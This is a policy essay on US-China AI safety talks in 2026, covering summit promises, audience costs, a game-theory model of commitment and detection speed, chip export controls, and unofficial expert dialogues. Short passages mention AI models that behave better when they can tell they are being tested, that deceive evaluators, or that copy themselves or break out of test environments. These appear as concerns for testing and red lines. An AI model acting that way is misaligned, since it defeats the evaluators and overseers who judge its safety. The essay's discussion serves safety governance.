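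Kimmel's poll offers some support for the idea that a leader's approval matters. He asked seven former US officials who had taken part in government talks with China to rate twelve topics for an AI dialogue. They gave only two a better than even chance of progress, and one was nuclear risk, on which the presidents had already agreed. But seven people is a very small sample, and the presidents may have chosen the nuclear statement because it was the easiest thing to agree on.

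A leader's signal can also matter to people outside government. The Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, argued before the September summit that important groups might not engage with the idea of pacing frontier AI development until one of the two governments named it a priority.

### The Cai Qi rumour

MacCarthy and Schonander reported a rumour in July 2026 that Beijing was considering sending Cai Qi, who is much closer to Xi than He Lifeng is, to the first meeting. Cai is Xi's chief of staff and belongs to the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the party. He also chairs the cyberspace commission that the internet regulator serves, so if he had made a promise about testing models, he could have told the regulator to carry it out.

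Triolo saw the appeal of such authority but warned that it "only helps if both sides bring real cyber, AI, intelligence, and lab-level expertise". MacCarthy and Schonander worried that Cai would make the meeting more political and less technical.

In the end, He Lifeng led the Chinese side. His authority covers other parts of AI policy. He used to head the National Development and Reform Commission, which one of his protégés now runs. The leadership asked that powerful planning agency to coordinate AI policy after ChatGPT appeared. His current post is in the party commission on finance and the economy, which Xi chairs. Sheehan's map of the bureaucracy places the internet regulator under Cai, so a promise from He Lifeng about testing would probably need Cai's agreement or an order from Xi before it reached a company.

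### Mandates with little in them

If officials follow their leader closely, they will also follow one who wants little from the talks. As Xi's visit to Washington ended in September, Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and added that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. An American official could reasonably take that as an instruction to attend meetings but share nothing.

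Prescott (2026), in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, blames the two presidents for choosing ceremony over action at that summit. He cites a *WIRED* report that Trump had not approved the more formal version of the incident channel and China had not explicitly agreed to it. By then, the White House and the Chinese foreign ministry had both listed the channel among the summit's results, so a presidential announcement evidently doesn't always settle whether officials may proceed.

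Yet six weeks later Bessent said publicly that he expected an exchange on model testing. Either Trump had softened his position or Bessent had more freedom than Trump's words suggested. If Bessent did have more freedom, that would weaken the premise that officials never move ahead of their leader, at least in Washington.

In trade talks, negotiators often work out the terms before the leaders commit to them. The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in ‘Truly Great Meeting’* (2025) reported that the presidents' 2025 meeting in Busan formally approved what negotiators had already worked out in Kuala Lumpur. A supporter of the leaders-first view would reply that the presidents had sent the negotiators to Kuala Lumpur. That is true, but almost any official meeting follows some earlier instruction from a president, so by that standard leaders nearly always commit first. For AI, the important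 question is whether the presidents tell their negotiators what they may offer.

### The cost of breaking a public promise

The third premise draws on an idea from the political scientist James Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994). Fearon was writing about crises, in which each government knows how far it is willing to go but not how far its rival is, and both have a reason to bluff. A leader who makes a public threat and then backs down loses standing at home, a loss Fearon called an audience cost. Because a bluffer would fear that loss, a leader who keeps escalating in public gives the rival some evidence that the threat is serious. Fearon expected democracies to send such signals more convincingly, since voters can remove a leader who has embarrassed them.

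Michael Tomz tested whether the public reacts this way in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007). Americans in a survey read about a country that invaded its neighbour. In one version the president stayed out from the start, and in another the president threatened to intervene and then did nothing. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat. The theory has less support in historical cases. Snyder and Borghard studied American crises in *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011) and found that presidents usually avoid threats clear enough to make backing down difficult, and that the public cares more about the policy than about consistency.

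Jessica Chen Weiss extended the argument to China in *Powerful Patriots* (2014). Chinese leaders face no competitive elections, but they fear nationalist protests, which can turn against the government and are hard to suppress once they have grown. Allowing protests shows resolve because it makes compromise harder for Beijing, while stopping them early shows that it wants to calm things down. Weiss contrasts 1999, when the authorities permitted anti-American demonstrations after NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, with 2001, when they prevented them after an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided.

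Weiss and Allan Dafoe later ran survey experiments in China, which they reported in *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (2019). Respondents disapproved more of inaction when their government had explicitly threatened force, so something like an audience cost exists in China too. But respondents approved of vague threats that the government did not carry out.

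All this research concerns threats, and a promise of restraint works differently. A nationalist who would punish Xi for backing down over Taiwan is unlikely to punish him for breaking a promise to Trump to limit a Chinese weapon's autonomy. Many American voters would forgive a president for breaking a promise to Beijing, and some would applaud. The audiences in these studies make leaders afraid of looking weak to a foreign rival, and that fear could as easily lead them to break an AI promise as to keep it.

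The public also has to find out about the breach. Suppose breaking a promise would bring a president a gain worth 10 and, if the public found out, a loss worth 30. Fear of exposure would deter the president only if the chance of exposure were above one in three. People notice when a leader threatens war and no war follows, but they would have great trouble noticing that an army had changed the software in a command centre.

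Vague wording further reduces the political risk for leaders. Few voters could say what would count as breaking the Shenzhen agreement on military decisions. A signed text with a clear obligation, such as the one RealClearWire recommends, would expose the presidents to more embarrassment if they broke it, which may be one reason they haven't signed one.

This premise also conflicts somewhat with Kissinger and Allison's advice that the presidents talk privately, presumably so that they could be frank about risks and their own countries' failings. A private promise has no domestic audience. The presidents could talk privately first and publish something afterwards, but only the published part would carry an audience cost.

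Some supporters look to a leader's own ambitions instead. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, suggested that an "AI deal" with China could define Trump's legacy as a peacemaker. A president who wants to be remembered for a deal has a reason to maintain it, but only while in office.

### Meeting in person

Bessent has argued that frequent meetings are valuable in themselves. He told CNBC in November 2025 that four meetings between the presidents in a year would give the relationship "great stability" (Gandhi, 2025, *Trump may visit China in November 2026 to attend Apec Summit*).

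Marcus Holmes makes the most developed scholarly case for this belief in *Face-to-Face Diplomacy* (2018). He argues that people are fairly good at reading each other's intentions when they meet, because the brain partly simulates what it sees another person do and express. This challenges the assumption of many international relations theorists that states can't know each other's intentions. Holmes examines summits from Munich in 1938 to the end of the Cold War, and argues that meeting in person helped leaders reassure each other or detect hostile plans.

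The historical cases are suggestive, but historians can't test whether the leaders would have reached the same result by letter. The neuroscience is also contested, especially the role of mirror neurons, the brain cells Holmes relies on heavily in his explanation. And people are poor at spotting lies. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), Bond and DePaulo pooled about 200 studies and found that people told lies from truths correctly 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Most of those studies used strangers with little at stake, so leaders who meet repeatedly may do better.

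Even if Holmes is right, his argument supports a narrower claim than the third premise needs. A meeting may help Trump judge whether Xi is sincere, but it doesn't create worse consequences for Xi if he later changes his mind, unless Xi values the relationship itself. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank in Washington, doubts that Xi does. In *A grand display for Xi reveals the limits of Trump's summitry* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), he said that Trump appears to value the personal relationship as an end in itself, while Xi uses it to shape American choices. Singleton also said that relations had "stabilized at the top without stabilizing underneath".

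Woodside is the closest thing to a test of this view on AI. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister appeared serious there about wanting an emergency channel for AI. But the delegation Beijing sent to Geneva six months later showed little interest in the dangers such a channel would address. The Americans may have misread Xi, or his concern may have been real but never became an instruction that the foreign ministry's negotiators could use.

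## The view that leaders' promises on AI bind neither side

Seth Center, who led the State Department's team at Geneva, has a simpler explanation for what happened after Woodside. He told NPR, in an interview carried in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026), that the Americans had taken the presidents' mandate seriously, while the Chinese "decided to play for geopolitical advantage". If he is right, the Chinese negotiators may have understood their instructions but used the meeting for something their government wanted more.

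Sceptics conclude from cases like this one that a promise changes a government's conduct only if it changes what the government gains or loses, and that a sentence agreed at a summit rarely does. Sceptics in Beijing expect much the same behaviour from Washington.

### American doubts

Chris McGuire, who ran policy on China and AI at Biden's National Security Council and earlier worked on arms control with Russia, wrote *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* before the Beijing summit. He argues that the Chinese government worries less about terrorists with dangerous models than about falling further behind the United States. He put the gap at eight months, small enough for Beijing to believe it can catch up. A government in that position won't accept limits that keep it behind. If it did accept them, McGuire thinks, nobody could verify that it was following them, and it probably wouldn't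 be.

By September 2026 there was some evidence that Chinese leaders feared losing control of AI. Xi had named it as a risk in a July speech, and China's spy chief had just published an article warning that runaway AI could threaten the party's rule. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and attended the Geneva talks, didn't dispute the fear. But he told the Los Angeles Times (*AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington*, 2026) that it would be "a huge leap" to conclude that Beijing wanted a negotiated solution, particularly while it saw itself at a disadvantage. The party can, after all, tighten its control over Chinese AI companies without negotiating with Washington.

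Center suspects that Beijing may even see an opening in American AI executives' warnings that their own systems might be unsafe. He said China could let the Americans argue about slowing down while Chinese companies kept selling their models around the world.

Some of the distrust is older than AI. American officials have come to regret the terms on which China joined the World Trade Organization and those of the Obama-era cybersecurity talks. The Los Angeles Times described a pattern in which Beijing wins concessions by pleading that it is behind. Aalok Mehta, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told the paper in May that there was "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI, because they saw a winner-take-all race. Four months later Trump's team was still divided over whether to negotiate, and senior officials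 doubted that anyone could enforce or verify an agreement.

### Chinese doubts

Chinese sceptics base their argument on the same gap. If both countries promised to train nothing more capable than today's best model, the United States would keep that model and China would have promised not to catch up. An equal limit strongly favours the country that is ahead, which helps explain why, as Jake Sullivan observed, Chinese officials suspect a trap.

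According to McGuire, leading strategists in the Chinese military describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and think that Soviet concessions in arms talks with Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. McGuire is not a neutral source on Chinese thinking, but commentators in China say similar things about AI. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong, predicted in July that the September talks would produce "a handful of toothless risk management clauses". That prediction was fairly accurate. Chen also thought that Trump wanted an easy success before the midterm elections, and that Washington would use the talks to write global rules that kept other countries permanently behind.

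Americans who care about safety sometimes confirm these suspicions. According to Fudan University's summary, a policy essay from Anthropic proposed that the United States and its allies form a coalition to coordinate on AI risk, tighten chip export controls and help democracies lead the AI competition. A Chinese official could easily conclude that the first aim exists to serve the other two.

### Cheap talk and the commitment problem

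Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that a speaker gives up nothing to make and that nobody can enforce. Such statements can still be useful. If two friends lose each other in a railway station and one sends the message "I'm under the clock", the other can believe it because both want to meet. Statements like this are harder to trust when the speaker would gain by misleading the listener.

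The table shows two situations that two rival governments might face. In both, each government can hold back on some dangerous use of AI or race ahead with it. The numbers are invented, and a higher number is better for the government that gets it.

| Outcome | Restraint pays | Cheating pays |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 3 each |
| Both race | 1 each | 1 each |
| One races while the other holds back | 2 for the racer, 0 for the other | 5 for the racer, 0 for the other |

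When mutual restraint is the best outcome for both governments, a government that expects its rival to hold back does best by holding back too, since it gets 3 rather than 2. But a government that expects its rival to race will also race, to avoid getting 0. Mistrust can therefore lead both to race even though neither wants to. A statement from the leaders can help by giving each side a reason to expect restraint.

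Even then, a reassuring statement isn't foolproof. A government that has already decided to race has a reason to make the same statement, because its payoff is 2 instead of 1 if its rival holds back. The game theorist Robert Aumann made the general point in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990).

Where cheating brings a gain, a country does better by racing whether its rival holds back (5 rather than 3) or races (1 rather than 0). Both presidents may sincerely prefer mutual restraint to a race, and say so. Yet as soon as one country holds back, the other gains by breaking its word, and each knows this about the other. This is the commitment problem: a government can't bind its future self, and no court above the two states can hold it to its promise. James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), used the problem to explain why states sometimes fight wars that leave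 both worse off than a bargain would have. Sceptics therefore needn't think that Trump or Xi is lying, since the problem applies to honest promises too.

A promise to keep terrorists from using AI to make pathogens probably belongs in the middle column. A promise to stop training more capable models belongs in the right-hand column, at least for a government that sees AI as a winner-take-all race.

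### Why the speed of detection matters

The outcomes in the right-hand column seem better if the two governments face the same choice repeatedly, because each can then punish the other for cheating. Suppose they choose every three months, and each holds back until it discovers that the other has cheated, then races permanently. Discovering the cheating takes n of these three-month periods.

T (5) is the payoff from cheating, R (3) is the payoff when both hold back, and P (1) is the payoff when both race. The weight that a government puts on the next period compared with the present one is d, which is between 0 and 1. A government has a low d if it is impatient or doubts that the contest will last.

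A government that keeps its promise gets R in every period, which is worth R / (1 − d) in total. A cheat gets T for n periods and P ever after, which is worth [T(1 − dⁿ) + P·dⁿ] / (1 − d). Keeping the promise is at least as good as cheating when

dⁿ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With these payoffs, the right-hand side is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1), or 0.5. A government that cheats gains 2 in each period before discovery and loses 2 in each period afterwards. So restraint holds only if the government gives the periods after discovery at least half of the total weight it puts on present and future periods.

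d must be at least 0.5 if the rival discovers cheating after one period, and at least about 0.84 if discovery takes four. A government whose d is 0.8 would keep its promise if the rival needed nine months to catch it cheating, but break it if the rival needed a year. Neither the government's sincerity nor the wording of the text changes that result. This is why the doubts about verification among Trump's officials are so damaging, whatever Xi's intentions.

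A bigger prize for winning also makes promises harder to sustain. The Los Angeles Times reported that Trump wrote on social media in September, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A leader who believes this sees a higher T and a lower d, since after a decisive victory there may be nobody left to punish the cheating. If T is 9 instead of 5, d must be at least 0.75 for the promise to hold even when cheating is discovered after one period, and about 0.93 when discovery takes four.

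Real governments would not follow such a rigid rule. They would sometimes mistake an innocent act for cheating, and a permanent punishment would then start a race by accident. A milder punishment avoids this but deters less.

McGuire's remedy can be read as an attempt to change these numbers. He wants Washington to close the loopholes in its chip controls until the American lead grows to 18 or 24 months. China would then be more afraid of the deal collapsing, and would also expect the United States to catch it cheating by using superior models. In the example, if China's payoff from a race is −1 instead of 1, it will keep its promise with a d of 0.76, even if discovery takes a year.

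The same policy also affects American promises, which McGuire doesn't consider. A country with a two-year lead loses little if a deal collapses into a race it is winning. If the American payoff from a race were 2.5, the United States would need a d of about 0.95 to keep its word under the same conditions. A wide lead might therefore make Chinese promises more believable and American ones less so, and Chinese sceptics would have good reason to point this out.

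### Trump's remarks and the chip rule of November 16

Both camps could find support in Trump's remarks to reporters outside the White House on September 26, as Xi's state visit ended. Besides ruling out brakes on AI, Trump said "I would rather not integrate" and put the American lead at a year or a year and a half, according to CBS News. In the shorter quotations, Trump seems to accuse China of wanting to stop American progress. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera report, gives more of the exchange, in which the "they" Trump accuses appears to be the people calling for a slowdown. Trump compared their fears to the "hoaxes" of global warming and Russian collusion.

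So the line about brakes was mainly an answer to critics of AI at home, and only the refusal to share was about China. Neither remark broke anything agreed at the summit, where the presidents had promised little more than to exchange views. But Trump said the American lead was his reason for not sharing, and a Chinese negotiator could fairly assume that the policy will last as long as the lead does. Xi had sounded more open two days earlier, saying that the two countries had the "capability and responsibility" to manage AI for good and keep it under human control, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’: Xi urges AI safeguards at White House summit*. His statement didn't commit China to anything in particular either.

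On November 16, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power that they aren't allowed to buy. Earlier controls covered shipments of chips, and the new rule also covers who uses the chips after delivery, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will give a Chinese-owned company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates that with about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, but American companies that report on the shipments are exempt. The department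 expected the rule to take effect on November 19, the day of the summit.

The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the work, according to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Bessent's department therefore helped tighten the chip controls while he was leading the AI dialogue. He saw no conflict, telling CNBC in the interview quoted by The Straits Times that the agreement that people must take part in major military decisions had "nothing to do with competition".

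Chen Xia had predicted that Washington's policy of containing China would become more obvious after the midterms, and the rule came out about two weeks after the vote. The timing may be a coincidence, since lawyers had been waiting for the rule for some time and it also followed a scandal over the suspected smuggling of Nvidia chips. The rule didn't break a promise, because neither government's September text on AI mentions chips. But it does show that the AI dialogue hadn't softened Washington's approach to the competition. China's foreign ministry spokesman complained on December 4, warning against a "technological iron curtain", according to A News, which added that the latest restrictions had reportedly slowed work on some Chinese models.

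### Chips for safety

If promises from Washington and Beijing do little to bind either government on their own, one option is to offer concessions in exchange for stronger commitments. In a "chips for safety" deal, the United States would ease its controls on advanced AI chips, and China would commit to stronger safety measures. Singer (2026) describes and rejects this deal in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*.

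Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist at the Council on Foreign Relations, is the best-known defender of loosening chip controls in exchange for Chinese commitments on AI safety. He once supported the controls, but told The Wire China that they had left China only six months behind. Chinese companies publish the weights of strong models, which criminals and terrorists can then download. Mallaby wants both governments to review models before release and to stop companies from publishing the weights of powerful ones. If loosening the controls would secure that, he calls it "a trade worth considering". He wouldn't give them up unilaterally, and he isn't sure that Beijing would agree. His optimism rests on about 30 conversations during an eight-day visit, and the man who translated his book into Chinese warned him that the party had little interest in anything except going faster.

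In a podcast debate with Mallaby, published as the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working* (2026), McGuire argued that chip export controls hurt China more each year because training a leading model takes more and more computing power. He expects China to produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power in 2026 as American firms do. He also asked why Washington would trust China to keep its side of a deal once it had the chips and had caught up.

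That objection is another form of the commitment problem, because a chip stays in the Chinese data centre after delivery, while Beijing can abandon a safety rule whenever it likes. Washington could release chips in instalments, each one after a check on the previous promise, but only if someone is able to do the checking. Rented computing power would be a better thing to offer, since the owner can cut it off. McGuire himself saw some merit in having Chinese companies depend on American cloud services for that reason, though he admitted that identifying the customers would be complicated. The November rule now restricts such rentals in other countries.

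Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in staying ahead, makes a different argument for strict controls. According to the news site Domino Theory, the company warned in a memo that if Chinese models caught up, companies in both countries would rush their products out and both governments would hesitate to regulate. Paul Triolo answered that Anthropic hadn't explained how safety talks would survive "sharper competitive denial". He thinks publicly describing Chinese progress as theft would make technical talks harder. The pressure on companies that Anthropic describes and the harm to talks that Triolo describes are both real risks.

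It is also unclear how much Beijing would concede for American chips. Jamieson Greer said that chip controls didn't come up at the Beijing summit, according to Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026), although American sceptics had predicted since Geneva that China would turn any safety talks into a demand for chips. Greer later said the same of the AI discussion in New York. Trivium noted that by May China was restricting imports of American chips to build up its own industry. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Media Briefing*, held during the summit, McGuire said that Washington had licensed the sale of 750,000 H200 chips, enough to triple the computing power that China could add that year, and that the Chinese side was holding up the sales. According to Trump, Xi said he wanted China to make its own chips. In November Bessent still noted a "paucity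 of orders".

This weakens the case for the trade, since a government that leaves licensed chips unbought may not give up much to get more. It also counts against the sceptics' prediction, at least so far. But the H200 isn't Nvidia's best chip, and Beijing's protest in December suggests it would still like the controls lifted.

For now, people who disagree about much else want to keep export controls out of the AI talks. MacCarthy and Schonander want this so that the talks stay modest and technical, while McGuire wants it so that Washington can tighten the controls.

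### Promises that suit both sides

"No one's saying we shouldn't talk with the Chinese about these issues," McGuire told Mallaby. At the May briefing, he supported cooperation to keep AI from creating a biological weapon that kills people in both countries. As a Cold War precedent, he cited the locks American engineers had developed to stop anyone without a code from arming a nuclear weapon. The United States quietly cooperated with Moscow on the technology. Americans were safer if a thief couldn't use a Soviet weapon, and the Soviets wanted the same protection.

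Promises of this kind avoid the commitment problem because neither side gains by cheating. They would be unnecessary if each government knew what the other wanted, since each would then do the same thing without a promise. But even when both would benefit from restraint, they can still race because each fears that the other will, so it helps each to learn that its rival does not want to race. According to VOA, McGuire told a panel after the September summit that the results might be close to the most the relationship would allow, but that dialogue could still build confidence and help both governments understand the risks.

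It can be hard to tell which promises suit both sides. A promise to keep dangerous models from criminals may suit both only in part. China has strong reasons to guard such models against thieves at home, but Mallaby suggested that Beijing might restrict a model as capable as Mythos within China and still let companies publish its weights abroad, where it would mainly disrupt Western networks. A promise to guard the model would then need little monitoring, but someone would have to check that China kept a promise not to publish the weights.

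Center, a sceptic, reached a similar position. He ruled out a "mega treaty" to slow AI down, but thought the two governments might reach narrow agreements where both faced a specific danger to their security. He wanted a way to test and verify whatever China agreed to.

Despite his doubts, Remler had argued in May for talks on military AI. Stokes and Remler (2026) reasoned that successful talks would lower the risk of war, and that if China walked out or grandstanded, Washington would look like the responsible party. Writing for CNAS (2026), the Washington think tank where both work, they conceded that Beijing's poor record on earlier commitments, including a 2015 cybersecurity deal, was "cause for vigilance".

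## The view that experts should exchange methods without bargaining

If a government can put so little trust in a rival's promises, one option is to stop asking for them. In a July 2026 article, MacCarthy and Schonander say they want technical experts in both governments to meet often and tell each other how they find and reduce particular dangers in AI models, with neither government giving anything up in return. They rule out a treaty, a trade of chips for safety and even shared norms as goals. The two sides might eventually discuss red lines, once regular contact has restored some trust.

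In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) calls this "AI safety in parallel". Each country keeps building stronger models and also works to make them safer because its own security requires it, whatever the other country does. Sheehan takes this view partly because even the best researchers in either country don't know how to keep models safe as they become more powerful. He therefore cares less about whether the two governments agree to do the same things than about whether both get better at making models safe.

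MacCarthy and Schonander see the Lima statement on nuclear weapons as a model. They think each government already had its own reasons for keeping the decision to use them under human control, and the presidents negotiated only when and where to say so.

### From a shared description to a domestic rule

The exchange would start from a shared account of the dangers, much of which already exists. More than 100 experts contributed to the latest International AI Safety Report, which the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. China Daily reported that more than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, nominated or supported the experts. Xiao would organise the AI dialogue around the report's three categories: misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions of advanced systems, and systemic risks such as the effect on jobs. She expects the earliest progress on misuse. MacCarthy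 and Schonander's list is narrower and leaves out social questions.

In *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* essay reprinted by QOSHE, Christina Knight and Scott Singer suggest that the United States and China discuss how to look for dangers without revealing what they find. Experts could compare how they organise red teams, which deliberately attack a model's safeguards, but keep the successful attacks secret. Some safety techniques also make a model more capable, which worries people who want to stay ahead. Sheehan's rule of thumb is that if a technique makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, Americans should probably want even an adversary to use it.

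Each country then acts at home. For example, American testers might explain how they check whether a model behaves better when it can tell it is being tested. A Chinese laboratory might then try the check on its own models, find the same problem, and persuade the regulator to require the check before release. The US government would owe nothing in return and might never hear about the requirement. Sheehan thinks Americans could also learn from how China registers and tests models, though not from its censorship.

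Knight and Singer cite gene editing as a precedent. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos. Scientists around the world objected, and the Chinese government, which had at first praised the work, punished him. It later outlawed unauthorised editing of this kind and set up a national ethics committee. Nobody had to offer China anything in return for those rules. But China gave up little by banning a practice that most scientists condemned, and Knight and Singer say only that the rules match Western ones "at least on paper".

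AI itself provides better evidence that the two countries' experts now have something to discuss. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 language models in seven areas of extreme risk and found biological and chemical dangers in most of them. According to Singer, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the lab's results were similar to his own company's.

### Trust in the other side's understanding

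If a Chinese official says that Beijing takes a danger "very seriously" and is testing for it, Sheehan doesn't think the Americans should believe the claim, but they can ask how Beijing is testing. He argues that a long technical conversation often shows whether the other side has thought hard about a problem and built anything to deal with it. The Americans would still have to guess what China will do, but with better information.

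Chris Meserole, who helped found the dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University, described an argument for haste in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), the transcript of a public discussion. The argument was that if the other side doesn't understand how AI can fail, it won't bother with safeguards, so we have to skip them too. In the dialogue's early rounds, each team wrote memos on how it thought AI systems fail, and Meserole believes these helped to defeat the argument. His evidence is a participant's memory of a private meeting, but the reasoning is sound where both governments would rather hold back and each fears that the other will race.

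Former US officials gave Chow (2026) a more self-interested reason for the talks, which is that they would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Chinese officials can also read this argument, and it gives them a good reason to send people who will say very little.

Supporters also think that bargaining would harm safety research. The research takes years of effort on a problem that keeps changing, and Sheehan doubts that anyone will do it well as a half-hearted concession to a foreign government. He would leave the talks if Chinese officials wanted only to trade safety for chips.

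### What the unofficial talks have produced

The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue is the longest trial of this approach. It grew out of a conference in Beijing in July 2019, where the Americans approached Fu Ying, and the first round took place that October. Fourteen rounds had taken place by June 2026, according to a Chinese-language essay collection from the Tsinghua centre.

For the first few years the teams published nothing, which Meserole thinks helped people speak freely. They also played war games. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution wrote scenarios in which an AI system causes an accident and nobody can tell from the text whether the system is American or Chinese. At in-person meetings, Americans and Chinese played on the same team.

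The main joint product is a glossary of AI terms, published in August 2024. The participants had noticed early on that they couldn't understand each other precisely because they lacked shared definitions. Dong Ting of Tsinghua recalled that everyone agreed on the need to manage risk, but kept running into the question of what the risks were. When the group discussed "meaningful human control", she said, it was also trying to work out why the two countries understood the phrase differently. Xiao thought the dialogue had met its original aims, but admitted that tension between the governments had limited its progress.

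In 2026 the participants discussed AI risks from terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors. They produced a set of signed essays, so the two teams haven't endorsed a common text. Chan, in *AI risks from non-state actors*, proposes common safety guidelines for releasing models, shared information about people who have tried to misuse them, and emergency lines between the governments. Qi Haotian, on the Chinese side, would start with what he calls "parallel safety practices", such as limits on the information models will give about chemical and biological weapons. He expects small steps like these to build trust between officials without exposing them to much political risk.

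Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings supports Chan's ideas but doubts they will be enough. Because computers and biology laboratories are easy to hide, he thinks such measures will probably work only if the major powers act with a shared purpose. He ends by urging China and Taiwan to find a formula for coexistence, which a technical working group is unlikely to achieve.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading scientists from China, the West and elsewhere. At their Beijing meeting in March 2024, participants including Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao signed a statement of red lines. They wrote that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, or consistently mislead its designers and regulators about whether it could cross the other lines.

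### Did any of this reach the governments?

Participants in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue think it contributed to the presidents' agreement in Lima that humans should control nuclear launch decisions. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who leads the American team, said the two teams had agreed on that principle and that he was proud the presidents had endorsed it. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation pays for the dialogue, traced the presidents' agreement to the glossary.

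The dates fit, since the glossary came out three months before Lima. But the United States had already announced the same policy for its own forces in 2022, so the American half of the statement didn't need an unofficial dialogue. The Chinese half might have needed one, although the official talks in Geneva could also have prepared it. Neither government has said where its negotiators got the wording. MacCarthy and Schonander say the unofficial dialogue helped to prepare Geneva, but they don't explain how.

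It is similarly unclear whether the later texts influenced officials. The essays on non-state actors appeared shortly before Bessent adopted the same concern in May 2026, but he was talking about Mythos at the time. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, official guidance described in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, lists models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or break out of test environments. The scientists' red lines in Beijing included some of the same concerns two years earlier, but the scientists and the framework's drafters could have read the same research.

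The evidence that official work has influenced the experts is firmer. In 2022 the five recognised nuclear powers published a joint glossary of nuclear terms after ten years of difficult discussion. Xiao said this had encouraged the AI experts to try a glossary of their own.

Some unofficial work has had no visible effect on policy. In 2021 the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies and the Carnegie Endowment published a joint report on the danger that a cyberattack could disrupt nuclear command systems and be misread in a crisis. Jiang (2026), in a policy brief for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, writes that the concerns raised in this unofficial dialogue did not appear in US-China policy.

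### The technical bodies on each side

An official exchange needs government experts, or at least people whom officials listen to. The obvious American candidate is the Commerce Department's testing centre, which the Biden administration founded as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and then, in 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its nearest Chinese equivalent is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of institutions formed in early 2025.

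| Body | Place in the system | Main work | Power over companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Division of the US Commerce Department | Tests models and develops standards | None; companies cooperate voluntarily |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Network outside government, including Tsinghua and Shanghai AI Lab | Research and contact with foreign experts | None |
| Technical Committee 260 | China's cybersecurity standards committee | Writes standards and the Governance Framework | The framework is only guidance |
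| Cyberspace Administration of China | Internet regulator | Registers models and requires tests before launch | Can enforce binding rules |

CAISSI is in poor shape. In November 2026, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. In April, the Commerce Department hired and fired one director within days, and the next resigned after a few months. Its annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. White House officials had recently asked its staff to report to them informally. Critics feared that politics would affect its findings, though others thought closer ties to Trump might bring the centre more influence and money.

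Knight and Singer recommend the Chinese association's members because they combine technical knowledge with "proximity to government power". Neither these scientists nor CAISSI's staff can order a company to do anything, but if the two groups met, the Chinese scientists could take what they learned to a regulator that can. According to The Indian Express, that regulator's generative AI rules apply only to companies that offer a service to the public in mainland China, and give no outside evaluator a continuing place inside a laboratory while a model is in training.

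The two groups have no ready-made place to meet. When governments formed an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024, they left China out.

### Experts who aren't allowed to share

An expert who works for a government can't freely describe its methods to a rival, because some are secret and others belong to companies. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but hadn't released it. It would be awkward for an American official to explain to the Chinese a document that the American public hasn't seen.

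Companies also have reasons to be careful. On September 8, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by collecting their output, a practice called distillation. China called the charge groundless. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* lists the private sector's absence as one obstacle to cooperation. But including the private sector would mean asking American companies to discuss their testing with firms that the US government says have been stealing from them.

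Individual researchers also take a risk. Xiao says they need to know that attending a meeting in good faith won't make it harder for them to travel or work abroad later. She concedes the main obstacles are "less technical than political". She would like both governments to avoid new sanctions just before a round of talks.

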